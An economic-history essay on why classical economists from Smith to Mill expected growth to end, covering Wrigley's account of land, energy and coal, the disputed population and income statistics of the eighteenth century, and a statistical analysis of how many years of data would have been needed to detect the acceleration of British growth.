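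Mill seems to have been thinking about machinery when he wrote this. He doubted whether all the inventions so far had "lightened the day's toil of any human being". In his view, they had allowed a larger population to live the same life of drudgery and had made some manufacturers rich. He expected machines to bring great changes in human destiny, but thought these had not yet begun. They would depend on population control and just institutions, he believed, and would come in the form of leisure.

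Mill first published this forecast in 1848 and still held it in the 1860s. A later edition of the chapter refers to the American Civil War, so he must have revised it in that decade, and he kept the forecast.

### Wrigley on land, energy and coal

Three able economists held this theory across half a century because, Wrigley argues, it described the world as it had been until then. He calls every economy before the Industrial Revolution an organic economy, one that got its food, nearly all its materials and nearly all its energy from plants and animals, and so from land.

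Food, wool, leather and timber came from land. Wrigley points out that metals depended on land too, because smelting took a great deal of heat, which came from wood or charcoal. Nearly all motive power came from the muscles of people, horses and oxen, fuelled by food and fodder. An ironmaster who wanted more charcoal needed woodland that could otherwise have grown corn. Merchants who expanded their trade needed more horses, which needed pasture. Growth in one part of the economy therefore raised costs in another, an effect Wrigley calls negative feedback.

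A physical limit lay behind the expectation that growth would end. In his 2003 lecture Wrigley estimated that the United Kingdom receives sunlight each year equal to more than 22 billion tons of coal, of which plants capture only 0.1 to 0.4 percent. He thought plants could have supplied at most the energy of about 40 million tons of coal a year, and much of that was out of reach on hillsides, in fallow fields or in other animals. His later book gives 56 million tons for England and Wales alone, so these figures are rough. Food was also an inefficient source of power, because a man uses about 1,500 kilocalories a day just to stay alive. That leaves at most 1,000 for work if he eats 2,500, and 2,000 if he eats 3,500.

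In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries the Dutch had efficient farms, busy markets and large deposits of peat to burn, and they were richer than the English. Their growth slowed late in the seventeenth century. The share of Dutch people living in towns of at least 5,000 fell from 33.9% in 1700 to 29.5% in 1800, when the English share had reached 27.5%. Smith thought Britain was following the Dutch path, and Wrigley thinks Smith was right about the Britain he knew. Growth along that path is asymptotic, meaning it slows as the economy approaches a ceiling.

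Coal removed this limit because it came from plant growth accumulated over millions of years, so burning it took up no farmland. An acre of woodland produced roughly one ton of dry wood a year, and two tons of dry wood give about as much heat as one ton of coal, so each ton of coal burned in a year replaced the yield of about two acres. In the early nineteenth century British mines produced more than 20 million tons a year. Replacing that with firewood would have taken some 40 million acres, more than the whole area of England and Wales.

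Wrigley's figures for energy use in England and Wales, which he also gives in a VoxEU article, cover three centuries. The table shows them in terajoules a year, with human and animal energy combined into one figure and wind and water into another.

| Period | People and draught animals | Firewood | Wind and water | Coal | Total | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 35,960 | 21,490 | 750 | 6,930 | 65,130 | 11% |
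| 1600–09 | 40,620 | 21,810 | 1,090 | 14,540 | 78,060 | 19% |
| 1650–59 | 53,780 | 22,200 | 1,780 | 39,060 | 116,820 | 33% |
| 1700–09 | 60,110 | 22,480 | 2,350 | 84,000 | 168,940 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 63,370 | 22,560 | 4,110 | 140,810 | 230,850 | 61% |
| 1800–09 | 76,100 | 18,540 | 13,760 | 408,680 | 517,080 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 117,890 | 2,240 | 26,060 | 1,689,100 | 1,835,300 | 92% |

Over 290 years, coal use rose about 244-fold while the population of England rose 5.5-fold, so coal use per head rose about 44-fold. That is five and a half doublings, or one every 53 years, which agrees with Wrigley's statement that it doubled roughly every half-century.

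### Why they did not see what coal meant

Coal was well known. It supplied half of the country's energy when Smith was born and about four fifths when Ricardo was writing, and Londoners had heated their homes with it for generations.

Wrigley's main answer is that for most of this time coal supplied only heat. It could boil salt, bake bricks and warm a house, but it couldn't pull a plough or a waggon. Even an economy with plenty of coal still relied on farmland to feed the people and animals that did most of its work. The steam engine changed this only slowly, and horses moved most goods on land until the railways. Ricardo died in 1823 and Malthus in 1834, so neither saw a railway network.

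The steady growth in coal use also hid its importance. Use per head had doubled every fifty years since the reign of Elizabeth I, so people around 1800 had no obvious reason to think that something new was happening. They also could not see the land that coal saved. In the table, firewood use is almost flat from the 1560s to the 1750s, so coal had not released any large area of woodland for farming. It had met new demand for heat that would otherwise have required planting more forests.

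The classical economists also had no separate category for the energy from coal. They divided the sources of production into land, labour and capital, and Ricardo's short chapter on mines applies his theory of rent to them, treating a mine as a kind of land with good and bad seams. No one then had a common measure for the heat in a fire and the work of a horse, and scholars agreed on the conventions behind figures like Wrigley's only in recent decades.

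Ricardo once came close to seeing that production could escape the limits of land. In his chapter on profits he remarks that iron and copper goods would not become more expensive as corn did, because they contain nothing grown on the surface of the earth. This would have been wrong in an organic economy, where smelters burned charcoal made from wood. It was roughly true of British iron in 1817 because ironmasters had switched to coke, which is made from coal. But Ricardo used the observation only to work out which prices would rise.

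Mill's expectation that growth would end is harder to excuse, because by the 1850s coal supplied more than nine tenths of the country's energy and railways ran between all the main towns. But he counted minerals among the things that come from land, and a mine eventually becomes more expensive to work. Wrigley concedes that coal is a stock that will run out, and leaves open whether the escape from the limits of land is permanent.

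### Did they leave room for lasting growth?

Wrigley may seem too hard on the economists to someone who reads their own books. Ricardo gave no date for the end of growth and thought improvements would repeatedly interrupt the fall in profits. He also thought that everything except food could increase "almost without limit". In his later work, Malthus saw a way for labourers to escape poverty, and Mill wrote of a limit that kept moving away. One could read these economists as describing what would happen if progress stopped, which they did not expect soon.

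Wrigley's best reply is in *The classical economists* (2016), a chapter of his later book. He accepts that the economists understood the gains from specialisation, better transport and secure contracts, and that they knew England had advanced greatly in the previous two centuries. But he writes that they "were explicit in rejecting" the possibility of exponential growth, though some readers have credited them with showing that it was possible. They expected an expansion to lose momentum and probably turn into decline, and saw no reason to expect most people to be better off after it than before.

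The texts support Wrigley on the main point. Ricardo wrote that the laws of nature made the effect of poorer land on profits permanent, and Mill wrote that it was impossible to avoid the stationary state in the end. Growth could be prolonged repeatedly, but it would still end. Wrigley is less convincing about living standards, at least for Mill, who argued at length that labourers could be well paid in a stationary country. Wrigley's summary names only Smith, Malthus and Ricardo, and it fits what Malthus wrote in 1798 better than what he wrote in 1826.

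The critics are also right that the theory did not imply that growth would end soon. Ricardo could not work out from his arithmetic whether improvements would hold off the fall in profits for ten years or two hundred. To find out, he would have had to measure how fast yields, wages and output were changing.

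## What statistics contemporaries had

Ricardo had no official national accounts, the yearly tables that add up what a country produces and earns. The British government first published them in 1941. In 1800, anyone who wanted to know how fast output per head was growing needed the value of output at two dates, the change in prices between them, and the population at both. For more than a century, a few private individuals had tried to estimate some of these numbers from tax returns, church registers and each other's books. They called this political arithmetic, and Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that he had no great faith in it.

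### Estimates of national income

William Petty, a physician and surveyor, drew up the first set of national accounts in 1665, putting the yearly income of England and Wales at £40 million. In 1696 Gregory King, a herald, made similar estimates for 1688. Slack (2005), in *Measuring the national wealth in seventeenth‐century England*, finds that Petty's work heavily influenced King's, and that both probably underestimated incomes because there was so much they could not measure.

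King divided the population into ranks, from lords down to paupers. For each rank he estimated the number of families, the average household size and the average income, and then multiplied. A rank of 50,000 families with £40 a year each, for example, added £2 million to the national total. Where he could, he used records of taxes on hearths, windows, heads and marriages. His figures for poorer families are the weakest part of his table. His population total of 5,500,520 was more accurate, and The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Capital and Labour* compares it with a later estimate of 5.2 million.

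Joseph Massie, who wrote on trade and taxes, updated King's table for 1759. Patrick Colquhoun, a London magistrate, revised it extensively after the census of 1801. A reader in 1806 could compare three tables, with gaps of about seventy and forty years between them. They might show that the country had become richer, but not when growth had sped up. Massie and Colquhoun both started from King's table, so any of his mistakes they kept made the country look more stable than it was.

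In 1799 the prime minister, William Pitt the Younger, introduced the first modern income tax to help pay for the war with France. He estimated the national income at £125 million. Other writers quickly published much higher figures. Thompson's *Measuring the national wealth in late-18th century Britain* lists £209–217 million from Henry Beeke, £236–243 million from Benjamin Bell and £222 million from Colquhoun. Pitt's figure was lower partly because he had exempted labourers' wages from the tax. Beeke and Bell included more kinds of income, and they aimed partly to cast doubt on Pitt's revenue forecasts.

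Even the three fuller estimates range from £209 million to £243 million, a difference of about 16%. If total output grew by about 1% a year, as Crafts estimates for the late eighteenth century, it would have taken some fifteen years to rise from the lowest figure to the highest. Thompson says that Bell and Beeke made very different assumptions about how much land and labour the country had, and that their results depended heavily on conjectures about population.

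Their purpose also limited what they recorded. Thompson (2012), in *The first income tax, political arithmetic, and the measurement of economic growth*, argues that most of these writers described the economy in ways that reflected their views on who should pay tax, and were not trying to trace changes in its structure, such as a shift from farming to industry.

### Trade and tax records

Customs officers kept the most regular economic figures. From 1696 an Inspector-General recorded the quantities of goods imported and exported, and his clerks multiplied each quantity by a price. They set most of these prices, which historians call official values, around 1700 and rarely changed them. The totals therefore measured the volume of trade at old prices, unaffected by inflation.

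But a fixed price becomes misleading when the real price changes a lot. Suppose a yard of cotton cloth has an official value of two shillings, and better machines cut its real price to sixpence, a quarter of that. If merchants export twice as many yards as before, the official figures show exports doubling, although the merchants earn half as much. For goods that became more expensive, the official figures understated the growth in the value of exports. From 1798 exporters also had to declare what their goods were really worth, but there were no earlier declared values to compare these with.

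The customs books recorded the sixfold rise in raw cotton imports during the 1780s, so anyone who saw the figures could tell that the cotton trade was booming. But the books left out smuggled imports, and they did not cover goods made and sold within the country, which made up most of the economy.

Tax receipts covered more of what people bought, but they also changed whenever Parliament altered a duty or officials collected it better. Adam Smith, who was a customs commissioner, wrote in a letter of December 1785 that Scotland's net customs revenue was at least four times what it had been seven or eight years earlier (quoted in *The Population Question*, a chapter of John Rae's life of Smith, on Econlib). He said the causes would take too long to explain in a letter. Britain had been at war with its American colonies at the earlier date, and in 1784 Parliament had cut the duty on tea to make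 smuggling less profitable, so Scottish trade need not have grown anything like fourfold.

### Was the population growing or shrinking?

From the late 1760s until after 1800, well-informed people disagreed about whether England's population had grown or shrunk since 1688. Smith had complained of pamphlets claiming that the population was falling, but the most prominent advocate of that view was a competent mathematician.

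Richard Price was a dissenting minister in what is now east London. Around 1767 he began to help local annuity societies, clubs that promised pensions to members or their widows and often charged too little to pay them. Finding the errors in their calculations led him to study life expectancy and the size of the population. In 1769 the Royal Society heard his paper on the subject, written as a letter to Benjamin Franklin. He set out his views most fully in an essay of 1780.

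There had been no census, so Price estimated the population from the number of houses. For 1688 he used a figure of 1,319,215 houses from Charles Davenant, an official who had written on taxes and trade in the 1690s. At six people to a house, that made 7,915,290 people. For 1780 Price used the returns of the taxes on windows and houses, which gave fewer than a million houses and therefore fewer than six million people. Accounts of the essay differ on the multiplier. According to Econlib, he allowed five people to a house, which gives a fall from about 6.6 million to under five million. The multiplier changes the totals but hardly affects the percentage decline. If each house held the same number of people at both dates, the population had fallen by at least 24%, and Price thought it was nearly 30%.

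Price supported this with London's burial records and with falling revenue from the tax on strong drink. Towns were growing, but he thought they grew by emptying the countryside and were deadlier than plague or war. He blamed the decline in population on the army and navy, three long wars, emigration, large farms that had absorbed small ones, expensive food, taxes, debt and, above all, luxury.

The weak point was that the figures came from two different taxes. Davenant's figure came from the hearth tax, which had its own exemptions and evasions, and critics thought he had counted families, several of whom might share a house. The later figures came from the window tax, which missed many cottages because their owners did not have to pay. Two clergymen had already argued over those cottages in the Royal Society's journal in the 1750s. One started from 690,000 taxed houses and added at most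 200,000 cottages. The other believed there were more than 1.4 million houses in all, over half of them cottages, and 7.5 million people. Neither could prove the other wrong, because the law did not require anyone to report the cottages.

Price's choice of starting point also helped him find a decline. King had used tax records from the same period to estimate a population of 5.5 million, or about 4.2 people for each house in Davenant's count. If Price had compared King's total with his own upper limit of six million for 1780, he would have found no clear decline.

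William Eden, a politician and a friend of Smith, answered Price in 1780. He exposed faults in Price's figures and argued that both population and trade had grown, though he doubted that a census was feasible. Smith told Eden in 1785 that Price was "by no means an able calculator", and recommended a count of Scotland's population that Alexander Webster had organised in 1755. Webster had used parish ministers' lists of everyone old enough to answer questions on the Bible, and added a proportion for younger children.

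Even this better source showed no overall growth. According to Econlib, Webster compared his lists with those for 1779 and concluded that Scotland's population was about the same, because growth in the towns had made up for losses in the Highlands and on the farms. He had apparently told Smith over dinner that the population was increasing, but the clerk who had worked on the lists attributed the remark to the jollity of the evening, and Smith was glad to agree.

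Two fuller replies to Price came out in 1781. William Wales, a mathematics master who had sailed with Captain Cook as an astronomer, sent questions to old inhabitants about how many houses and cottages their parishes had around 1750, and was mobbed in Yorkshire for asking. He concluded that the population had grown. He also collected figures for London suggesting that cleaner streets, better water and better air had reduced deaths there.

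John Howlett, an Essex vicar, used baptisms and burials from parish registers instead of house taxes, comparing recent decades with the years around 1688. He concluded that the population had grown by a third since 1688 and by a sixth between 1760 and 1780, and had reached between eight and nine million. History Ireland's *A taxing enquiry* gives lower figures for both men, below five million for Price and above six million for Howlett, but they still differ by at least a fifth. Howlett also argued that luxury was not evidence of decline. A correspondent in the north had told him that people there ate at least ten times as much beef and wheat bread as in 1688, which he took as a sign of better farming.

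Most readers thought Howlett had won. A reviewer in the *Annual Register* found Howlett's book nearly decisive, but began to doubt again after reading a tract on how uncertain all the figures were. Price was less sure than his critics implied. He wrote in a postscript of 1783 that he might be influenced "too much by a desire to maintain an assertion once delivered", and hoped Parliament would one day investigate.

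Parish registers were also incomplete, because clergymen recorded baptisms rather than births and left out many families who worshipped elsewhere. The figures varied widely from year to year. Malthus warned in 1798 that the births and burials of five or ten years show how a population grew in those years, but not in the twenty years before or after.

### The census and what it settled

Parliament could have ended the argument much earlier by ordering a census. Vision of Britain, a website that reprints old census reports, traces the first proposal for a count to Thomas Potter, a mid-eighteenth-century MP, but nothing came of it. By 1800 the government was at war and short of food, and the rival estimates of national income had shown how much depended on guesses about population. Thompson sees these disputes as part of the background to the census of 1801. The act's title, as given in Vision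 of Britain's *Abstract of the Answers and Returns*, referred to an account of the population "and of the Increase or Diminution thereof", which left open the question Price had raised.

Census officials counted 8,872,980 people in England and Wales. This showed at once that the country was not nearly empty, but a single count can't show growth. So the government also asked clergymen for their old registers, and John Rickman, who ran the census, used them to work backwards. Vision of Britain's *Increase of the Population* reprints his method from June 1812. He first added soldiers and sailors to the 1801 count, which raised it to 9,168,000. In the years just before the census there were on average 263,409 baptisms a year, compared with 157,307 in 1700. If the same number of people produced the same number of baptisms at both dates, the population in 1700 was:

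9,168,000 × 157,307 / 263,409 ≈ 5,475,000

The same calculation gave 7,953,000 for 1780, a rise of 45% over the period in which Price had seen a fall.

Rickman knew that his estimates depended on how well clergymen had kept the registers. If they had been careless in earlier years, he would have underestimated the earlier population and exaggerated the growth. He checked for this by comparing baptisms with marriages, which the clergy had recorded reliably since an act that took effect in 1754. Between 1760 and 1810 there were always between 340 and 366 baptisms for every 100 marriages, with no upward trend, so the recording of baptisms did not seem to have improved. He had no such check for the years before 1754. Wrigley (2006), in *English county populations in the later eighteenth century*, says Rickman knew that his estimates for individual counties had wide margins of error.

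Later officials changed his figures a good deal. The 1861 census report, which Vision of Ireland's *Increase of the Population of England and Wales since 1651* reprints, raised the 1701 total to 6.12 million and lowered the 1781 total to 7.57 million. It also found a small fall in population between 1721 and 1741, when burials exceeded baptisms. Modern estimates use the registers of 404 parishes, which historians correct for gaps, unrepresentative parishes and growing numbers of nonconformists, as Wrigley explains in a passage quoted in UMass Dartmouth's *English Population, 1681-1841* (2018). These estimates put the population of England, without Wales, at about 5 million in the late 1680s and about 7.2 million in 1781.

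| Estimate | Area | About 1690–1700 | About 1780 | Change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, 1780 (six to a house) | England and Wales | 7.9 million | under 6 million | a fall of at least 24% | Taxed houses |
| Howlett, 1781 | England and Wales | 6 to 6.8 million (implied) | 8 to 9 million | up by a third | Mainly parish registers |
| Rickman, 1812 | England and Wales | 5.5 million | 8.0 million | up 45% | Census of 1801 and baptisms |
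| Census report, 1861 | England and Wales | 6.1 million | 7.6 million | up 24% | Censuses, baptisms and burials |
| Modern estimate | England | about 5 million | about 7.2 million | up by over 40% | 404 corrected registers |

Howlett was right that the population had grown, and his estimate of the increase was fairly close. Price was wrong about both the direction and the size of the change, but the population had grown little in the first half of the century, so it was not absurd to think it had stalled.

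This matters for judging output per head. Suppose that everyone had agreed that total output rose by half between 1688 and 1780. On Price's figures, output per head had then nearly doubled. On Howlett's it had risen by about an eighth. (In fact they had no agreed figure for output either.)

Even two censuses did not convince everyone that the population was growing. In January 1812, according to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, George Rose told the House of Commons that the population of Great Britain had grown by more than 1.6 million in ten years, counting the army and navy. Henry Brougham, a lawyer and reformer, was not sure the increase was real. He thought officials had missed people in 1801 because the job was new and because many people feared, from passages in the Old Testament, that counting a nation was unlucky. The second census would then include people the first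 had missed. Brougham also could not understand how the population could have grown so fast during a long war.

Rickman had expected to find omissions in the first census, but only about twenty small places out of 15,741 were missing. The registers for England and Wales omitted many births, but still showed 928,717 more baptisms than burials over the decade, more than two thirds of the increase he was trying to explain. Brougham's doubt, which was reasonable in January, was hard to defend after Rickman's report in June.

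### War prices and paper money

By then the figures for money had become harder to interpret. In February 1797, after fears of a French invasion led people to demand gold, the government told the Bank of England to stop exchanging its notes for it. The Bank did not fully resume gold payments until 1821. In the meantime, Britain used paper money whose value could drift from that of gold, fought an expensive war and had several bad harvests.

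Rose told the Commons that grain had cost an average of 30 shillings a quarter between 1775 and 1786, 40 shillings between 1787 and 1798, and 60 shillings between 1799 and 1810. Someone whose income doubled from the first period to the last could buy no more grain than before. Prices in some years were much higher than these averages. Rickman put wheat at 110 shillings in 1800, compared with an average of 54 shillings over the previous ten years.

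Contemporaries had no regular price index, so they could not confidently convert money incomes into real incomes. They also disagreed about why prices had risen. Ricardo blamed the Bank of England for issuing too many notes, while others blamed bad harvests and the war. The cause mattered because too much paper money might have raised all prices and wages together and left the country as prosperous as before, whereas scarcer food would have made most people poorer.

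After the bad harvest of 1795, the MP Samuel Whitbread proposed a minimum wage for farm workers, and Pitt had the bill rejected in February 1796. *Minimum Wage Regulation Bill and the Political Arithmetic, 1795-1796* (Fukagai, 2005) reports that both men referred to Price's estimate that real wages had fallen over the century, but they held opposite views of how farm workers were doing.

A contemporary who tried to calculate growth anyway would have concluded that income per head had more than tripled. Petty's £40 million divided by King's 5.5 million people gives about £7 a head in the late seventeenth century, and Colquhoun's £222 million divided by Rickman's 9.2 million gives about £24 in the early nineteenth. Crafts and Mills's modern trend rates imply that real output per head rose by only about 83% between 1665 and 1801. The rest of the apparent increase came from higher prices and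 Petty's low starting figure, and nobody at the time could have said how much of that increase to remove.

### Playfair's charts

William Playfair tried to judge Britain's prospects from the available figures in *An Inquiry into the Permanent Causes of the Decline and Fall* (1805), a book about why rich countries lose their wealth. He was unusually well placed to do it. He had worked as a draughtsman for Boulton and Watt when they were building their first engines, and in 1786 he had published the first line graphs of economic data, which showed England's imports and exports over the century. In 1805 he also published an edition of *The Wealth of Nations* with his own notes.

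The *Inquiry* has four charts. The first shows the rise and fall of every country notable for wealth or power from 1500 BC to 1805. Playfair admitted that "there are no materials in existence" for a very accurate view, but he did not think better figures would change the conclusion. The second compares the size, population and revenue of the European countries of his day. Where his sources disagreed, he used the one he thought most likely to be right. The other two cover England alone. He claimed to have used the most accurate documents for these, which for trade were the flawed customs records.

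Playfair saw that England was still rising, but he thought it had climbed far above the level its size and population would naturally give it, and that it should now try to keep what it had instead of seeking more power. He wrote that prosperity had to end in every country, though the ruin that had always followed might be avoidable. He rejected the idea that nations must age and die as people do, and thought good policy could resist their tendency to decline. He wrote his book to show how Britain might prolong its prosperity.

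Playfair based this forecast on the long chart, where Babylon, Egypt, Greece, Rome, Spain and the trading cities of the Baltic had all grown rich and then declined, rather than on the charts of England. A line that has risen for a century can't show whether it will keep rising, and he had no figures for output per head, which might have shown a change in its slope.

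## How long a change in growth takes to show in the figures

An official of Playfair's day would have struggled to tell that growth was changing even if he had had the true value of everything Britain produced each year, a correct price index and an exact count of the population. The new industries were a small part of the economy, and output varied a good deal from year to year.

### Small industries in a large economy

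The growth rate of an economy is an average of the growth rates of its parts, in which each part counts according to its size. Suppose that one industry produces 2% of output and grows by 10% a year, while everything else grows by 0.5%. Total output then grows by:

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.5% ≈ 0.7%

If an industry that makes up about 2% of output doubles in size about every seven years while the rest of the economy grows by 0.5% a year, it raises total growth only from 0.5% to about 0.7%. If both rates continued for twenty years, the industry would reach about 11% of output, and total growth would be a little over 1.5% a year.

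Cotton grew nearly that fast. The table gives Crafts's estimates for four industries, which Mokyr reproduces.

| Industry | Growth per year, 1700–1760 | Growth per year, 1760–1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 1.37% | 7.57% |
| Iron | 0.60% | 4.10% |
| Linen | 1.25% | 1.44% |
| Leather | 0.25% | 0.57% |

Cotton's share of the economy is harder to establish than its growth. Mokyr infers from calculations by the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey that all the modernising industries together made up only about a tenth of the economy in 1760. These included iron, engineering, heavy chemicals, mining, pottery, paper and parts of transport as well as cotton. If cotton made up 2% of output, its growth of 7.57% a year added about 0.15 percentage points to the annual growth of total output. Historians still argue about the share. Crafts and Harley object to Cuenca's cotton prices partly because the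 prices imply a much larger cotton industry in 1770 than anyone had supposed.

Mokyr gives an example with rounder numbers, in which the modern sector starts with 10% of output and grows by 4% a year, while the traditional sector grows by 1%.

| Years from the start | Modern sector's share of output | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 13% | 1.4% |
| 30 | 21% | 1.6% |
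| 50 | 32% | 2.0% |
| 75 | 50% | 2.5% |

Each sector grows at a constant rate throughout those 75 years, yet the growth rate of the total nearly doubles. The rise is very gradual, at less than a tenth of a percentage point in the first ten years. Mokyr thinks these numbers fit the British record rather well, and finds it unsurprising that the effects on the whole economy took until 1830 or 1840 to appear.

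Crafts and Harley go further, arguing that technical progress before 1830 was largely confined to a few industries, such as cotton, wool, iron and machinery, while most other manufacturing hardly changed. The economic historian Peter Temin disagrees. Britain also remained a successful exporter of linen, glass, beer, pottery, buttons, soap, candles and paper, which he thinks would be odd if those trades had not improved while cotton advanced rapidly. His evidence is indirect, because exports show only that British producers did well compared with foreign ones. If he is right, more of the economy was improving, but most trades improved slowly enough that the total still grew slowly.

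The sectors also affected each other. Mokyr mentions that gas lighting let craftsmen in old trades work longer hours, and that cheaper transport carried bricks to builders all over the country. Such links would have spread the gains sooner than a simple two-sector example suggests.

*The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium* (Harley, 2019) concludes that the textile inventions raised Britain's real income much less than they raised output, because prices fell. It reports that the relative price of a standard piece of printing cloth fell to about a fifth of its earlier level between the early 1780s and the late 1820s. Britain sold much of its cloth abroad, so foreign customers received part of the benefit. Between 1800 and 1850 the price of British exports fell by nearly half relative to the price of imports, so Britain had to export nearly twice as much to buy the same quantity of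 foreign goods. An official who counted yards of cloth would therefore have seen a much bigger change than one who measured what the country could buy.

### Good years, bad years and the trend

Harvests, wars and trade slumps moved output by far more than a few tenths of a percentage point a year. The time an official would have needed to see a change in the trend depends on the size of these swings and on whether their effects last.

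Suppose that the swings are typically 3% (their standard deviation), and that growth of output per head rises by 0.3 percentage points. The official compares equal numbers of years before and after the change. He will accept that growth has changed if the gap between the two growth rates is at least twice its standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate is likely to be off. If growth had not changed, he would see a gap that large, in either direction, only about one time in twenty.

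Take first the case where every shock is permanent. A bad year lowers output for good, and growth resumes from the lower level. If s is the typical swing and n the number of years in each period, the average growth rate over one period has a standard error of s/√n. The gap between two such averages has a standard error of s × √(2/n). A rise in growth of d equals two standard errors when:

d = 2 × s × √(2/n), so n = 8s²/d²

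With s = 3 and d = 0.3, this gives 8 × 9 / 0.09 = 800 years on each side. For a rise of one point, it gives 72 years.

Harvests mostly do not work like this. A wet summer ruins one crop, and the next year's crop is usually normal again, so output returns to its old path. The official can then draw the best straight line through the yearly figures (on a logarithmic scale, so that steady growth is straight) and compare the slopes before and after. The standard error of such a slope is about s × √(12/n³). It shrinks much faster than in the first case, because each extra year also makes the line longer. The condition becomes:

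d = 2 × s × √(24/n³), so n³ = 96s²/d²

The number of years of data needed on each side of a change in growth, n, is given by n³ = 96s²/d², where s is the standard deviation of output around its trend, in percent, and d is the change in trend growth, in percentage points. With s = 3, a rise of 0.3 points takes about 21 years to detect, and a rise of one point takes about 10.

The 3% is a round number. A better figure is 5.5%, the typical unexplained shock in the equation Crafts and Mills fitted to yearly output per head from 1270 to 1913. On their estimates, 53% of one year's departure from the trend carries over into the next year, and another 16% reappears two years after that. A shock's effects therefore add up to 1 / (1 − 0.53 − 0.16), or about 3.2 times its initial size. Over long periods, this is much the same as independent yearly swings of 5.46% × 3.2, or about 17.6%. For periods as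 short as those below, this shortcut overstates the wait by a few years.

The table gives the number of years on each side of the change. The middle column is for a change of 0.76 percentage points, the difference between Crafts and Mills's estimates of trend growth before 1822 (0.27%) and after it (1.03%).

| Yearly swings | Rise of 0.3 points | Rise of 0.76 points | Rise of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
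| 3%, permanent | 800 | 125 | 72 |
| 3%, reversed the next year | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| 5.5%, permanent | 2,650 | 413 | 239 |
| 5.5%, reversed the next year | 32 | 17 | 14 |
| 5.5%, fading gradually as estimated | 69 | 37 | 31 |

The last row is the most realistic for the series as a whole, but the 5.5% probably overstates the swings an official would have faced in 1820. It is an average over more than six centuries, including the Middle Ages, and some of it may come from errors in reconstructing the figures, which an official with perfect accounts would not have had. The realistic case for 1820 may lie between the second row and the last.

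A nineteenth-century official would also have had a long earlier record from which to estimate the old growth rate quite precisely, because growth had kept roughly the same trend since 1707. In the cases where shocks fade, this shortens the wait after the change by about a fifth, from 37 years to about 30 in the last row of the table. He could then have established around 1850, about when Mill published his *Principles*, that growth of output per head had risen after 1822. With swings of 3% that reversed at once, he could have done it in the early 1830s. Ricardo died in 1823, too early to have done it in any of the table's cases.

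Even these dates are optimistic. After that many years, the gap averages two standard errors, so the official would have an even chance of seeing a smaller one. For an 80% chance of a gap that large, he would have to wait about a quarter longer if the shocks fade, and nearly twice as long if they are permanent. The calculation also assumes that he knows the year when the trend changed. In practice he would have to search for it, and trying many dates will sometimes turn up a large gap by chance. A gradual rise, like the one in the two-sector example, is also harder to detect than a sudden one.

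In the classic decades of invention, growth rose too little for contemporaries to detect. Wrigley cites Crafts's estimates that national product per head grew by 0.31% a year in 1700–1760 and 0.35% in 1780–1801. To detect that rise of 0.04 percentage points among swings of 3%, an official would have needed about 81 years of figures on each side of the change if shocks reversed at once, and 45,000 years if they were permanent.

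A contemporary would have had to work out whether a shock would fade or be permanent. Crafts and Mills tested each period between their break dates, and in every one the evidence favoured shocks that fade. But when they tested the whole period after 1663 together, ignoring the changes of trend in 1707 and 1822, the shocks looked permanent. A contemporary who did not already know when growth had changed could therefore have concluded that he needed centuries of data to find out whether it had.

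Crafts and Mills's smoothed trend does not require choosing break dates, but it would have helped a contemporary little. The variance of actual yearly growth was between 35 and 250 times that of the trend, and the standard error of trend growth was about 0.8 percentage points. Growth of output per head was reliably above zero from 1830 onwards by the loose test of one standard error, but it never was by the usual test of two, even at the end of the nineteenth century. Crafts and Mills point out that a forecaster relying on this method could not have ruled out a return to stagnation, though they think that would be the wrong conclusion. The errors also increase sharply near both ends of the record, and a contemporary is always at the end of it. Because of these larger errors, Crafts and Mills left the years after 1900 off their charts.

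Total output would have been a better guide, because population growth was also speeding up. In Crafts and Mills's simplest trend, total output grows by 0.60% a year before 1781 and 2.04% a year afterwards. By the same shortcut, detecting that change would take about 25 years of figures on each side. The real change was more gradual, and much of it came from faster population growth rather than higher output per head.

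### An observer in 1700

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has argued in an online discussion that an observer of growth figures might first have said around 1700 that the world was perhaps moving to a faster kind of growth. In the modern series he used for total world output, growth rose from 0.12% a year in 1600–1650 to 0.40% in 1650–1700. He meant that the warning comes late, because he believed the change was already unstoppable by then.

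Nobody in 1700 had the series of world figures, which historians compiled long afterwards. England had Petty's and King's rough estimates of national income, made about a generation apart, and eighty years later the pamphleteers Smith described were still arguing over whether the country was getting richer or poorer. The world figures are also doubtful. The fastest growth they show before 1700 is 0.47% a year between 1300 and 1350, although the Black Death reached England in 1348. Kokotajlo set that period aside as a recovery from earlier disasters and acknowledged that his data might be poor.

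The suggestion holds up better for England alone than expected. Crafts and Mills estimate that trend growth of output per head rose in 1663 from 0.03% a year to 0.84%. By the same shortcut, an official with perfect accounts would have needed about 36 years to detect the rise, or 28 with a long earlier record, so he could have reported it in the 1690s. But in 1707 the trend fell to 0.27%, and it stayed there for more than a century. He would have been right that growth had changed, since it never went back to nearly zero, but anyone who had expected the new pace to last would have been wrong for the rest of his life. With perfect figures, an observer in 1830 would have had one clear precedent for a burst of growth that faded.

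### Wages

Even without national accounts, people could perhaps have noticed the change in what their pay would buy. Historians have compiled several series of real wages, which differ on how large that change was.

*The Race Between Population and Technology* (Crafts and Mills, 2020) compares two estimates of real wage growth between 1780 and 1840. Charles Feinstein's series rises by 12% and Gregory Clark's by 46.5%, because the two historians used different price indices to convert money wages into real wages. Feinstein's figure is about 0.2% a year, or 2% in ten years, which no worker could have told apart from a run of good harvests. Clark's is about 0.6% a year, but his series has almost no trend from 1570 to 1799 and then grows by 1.26% a year until 1850. If he is right, workers could have noticed a change after 1800, though wartime prices would have obscured it at first. Most historians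 have accepted Feinstein's lower figure.

Robert Allen's real-wage series for London building workers has no trend from 1570 to 1850. These workers did not share in the gains of the industrial north. Crafts and Mills attribute the slow growth of the national average wage to stagnation in the south combined with considerable growth in the north. Builders in London could therefore have truthfully told a writer there that they were no better off than their grandfathers.

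These series measure daily pay or are built from it. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimated annual earnings and found that they were rising before the Industrial Revolution even though daily pay was flat, because people were working more days. A labourer who earned more by giving up his free Mondays would hardly have seen it as progress. Crafts and Mills joined this series to Feinstein's and found trend growth of 0.45% a year from 1660 to 1850. They fitted a single break, at 1660, so this series also has no turning point during the Industrial Revolution for a contemporary to notice.

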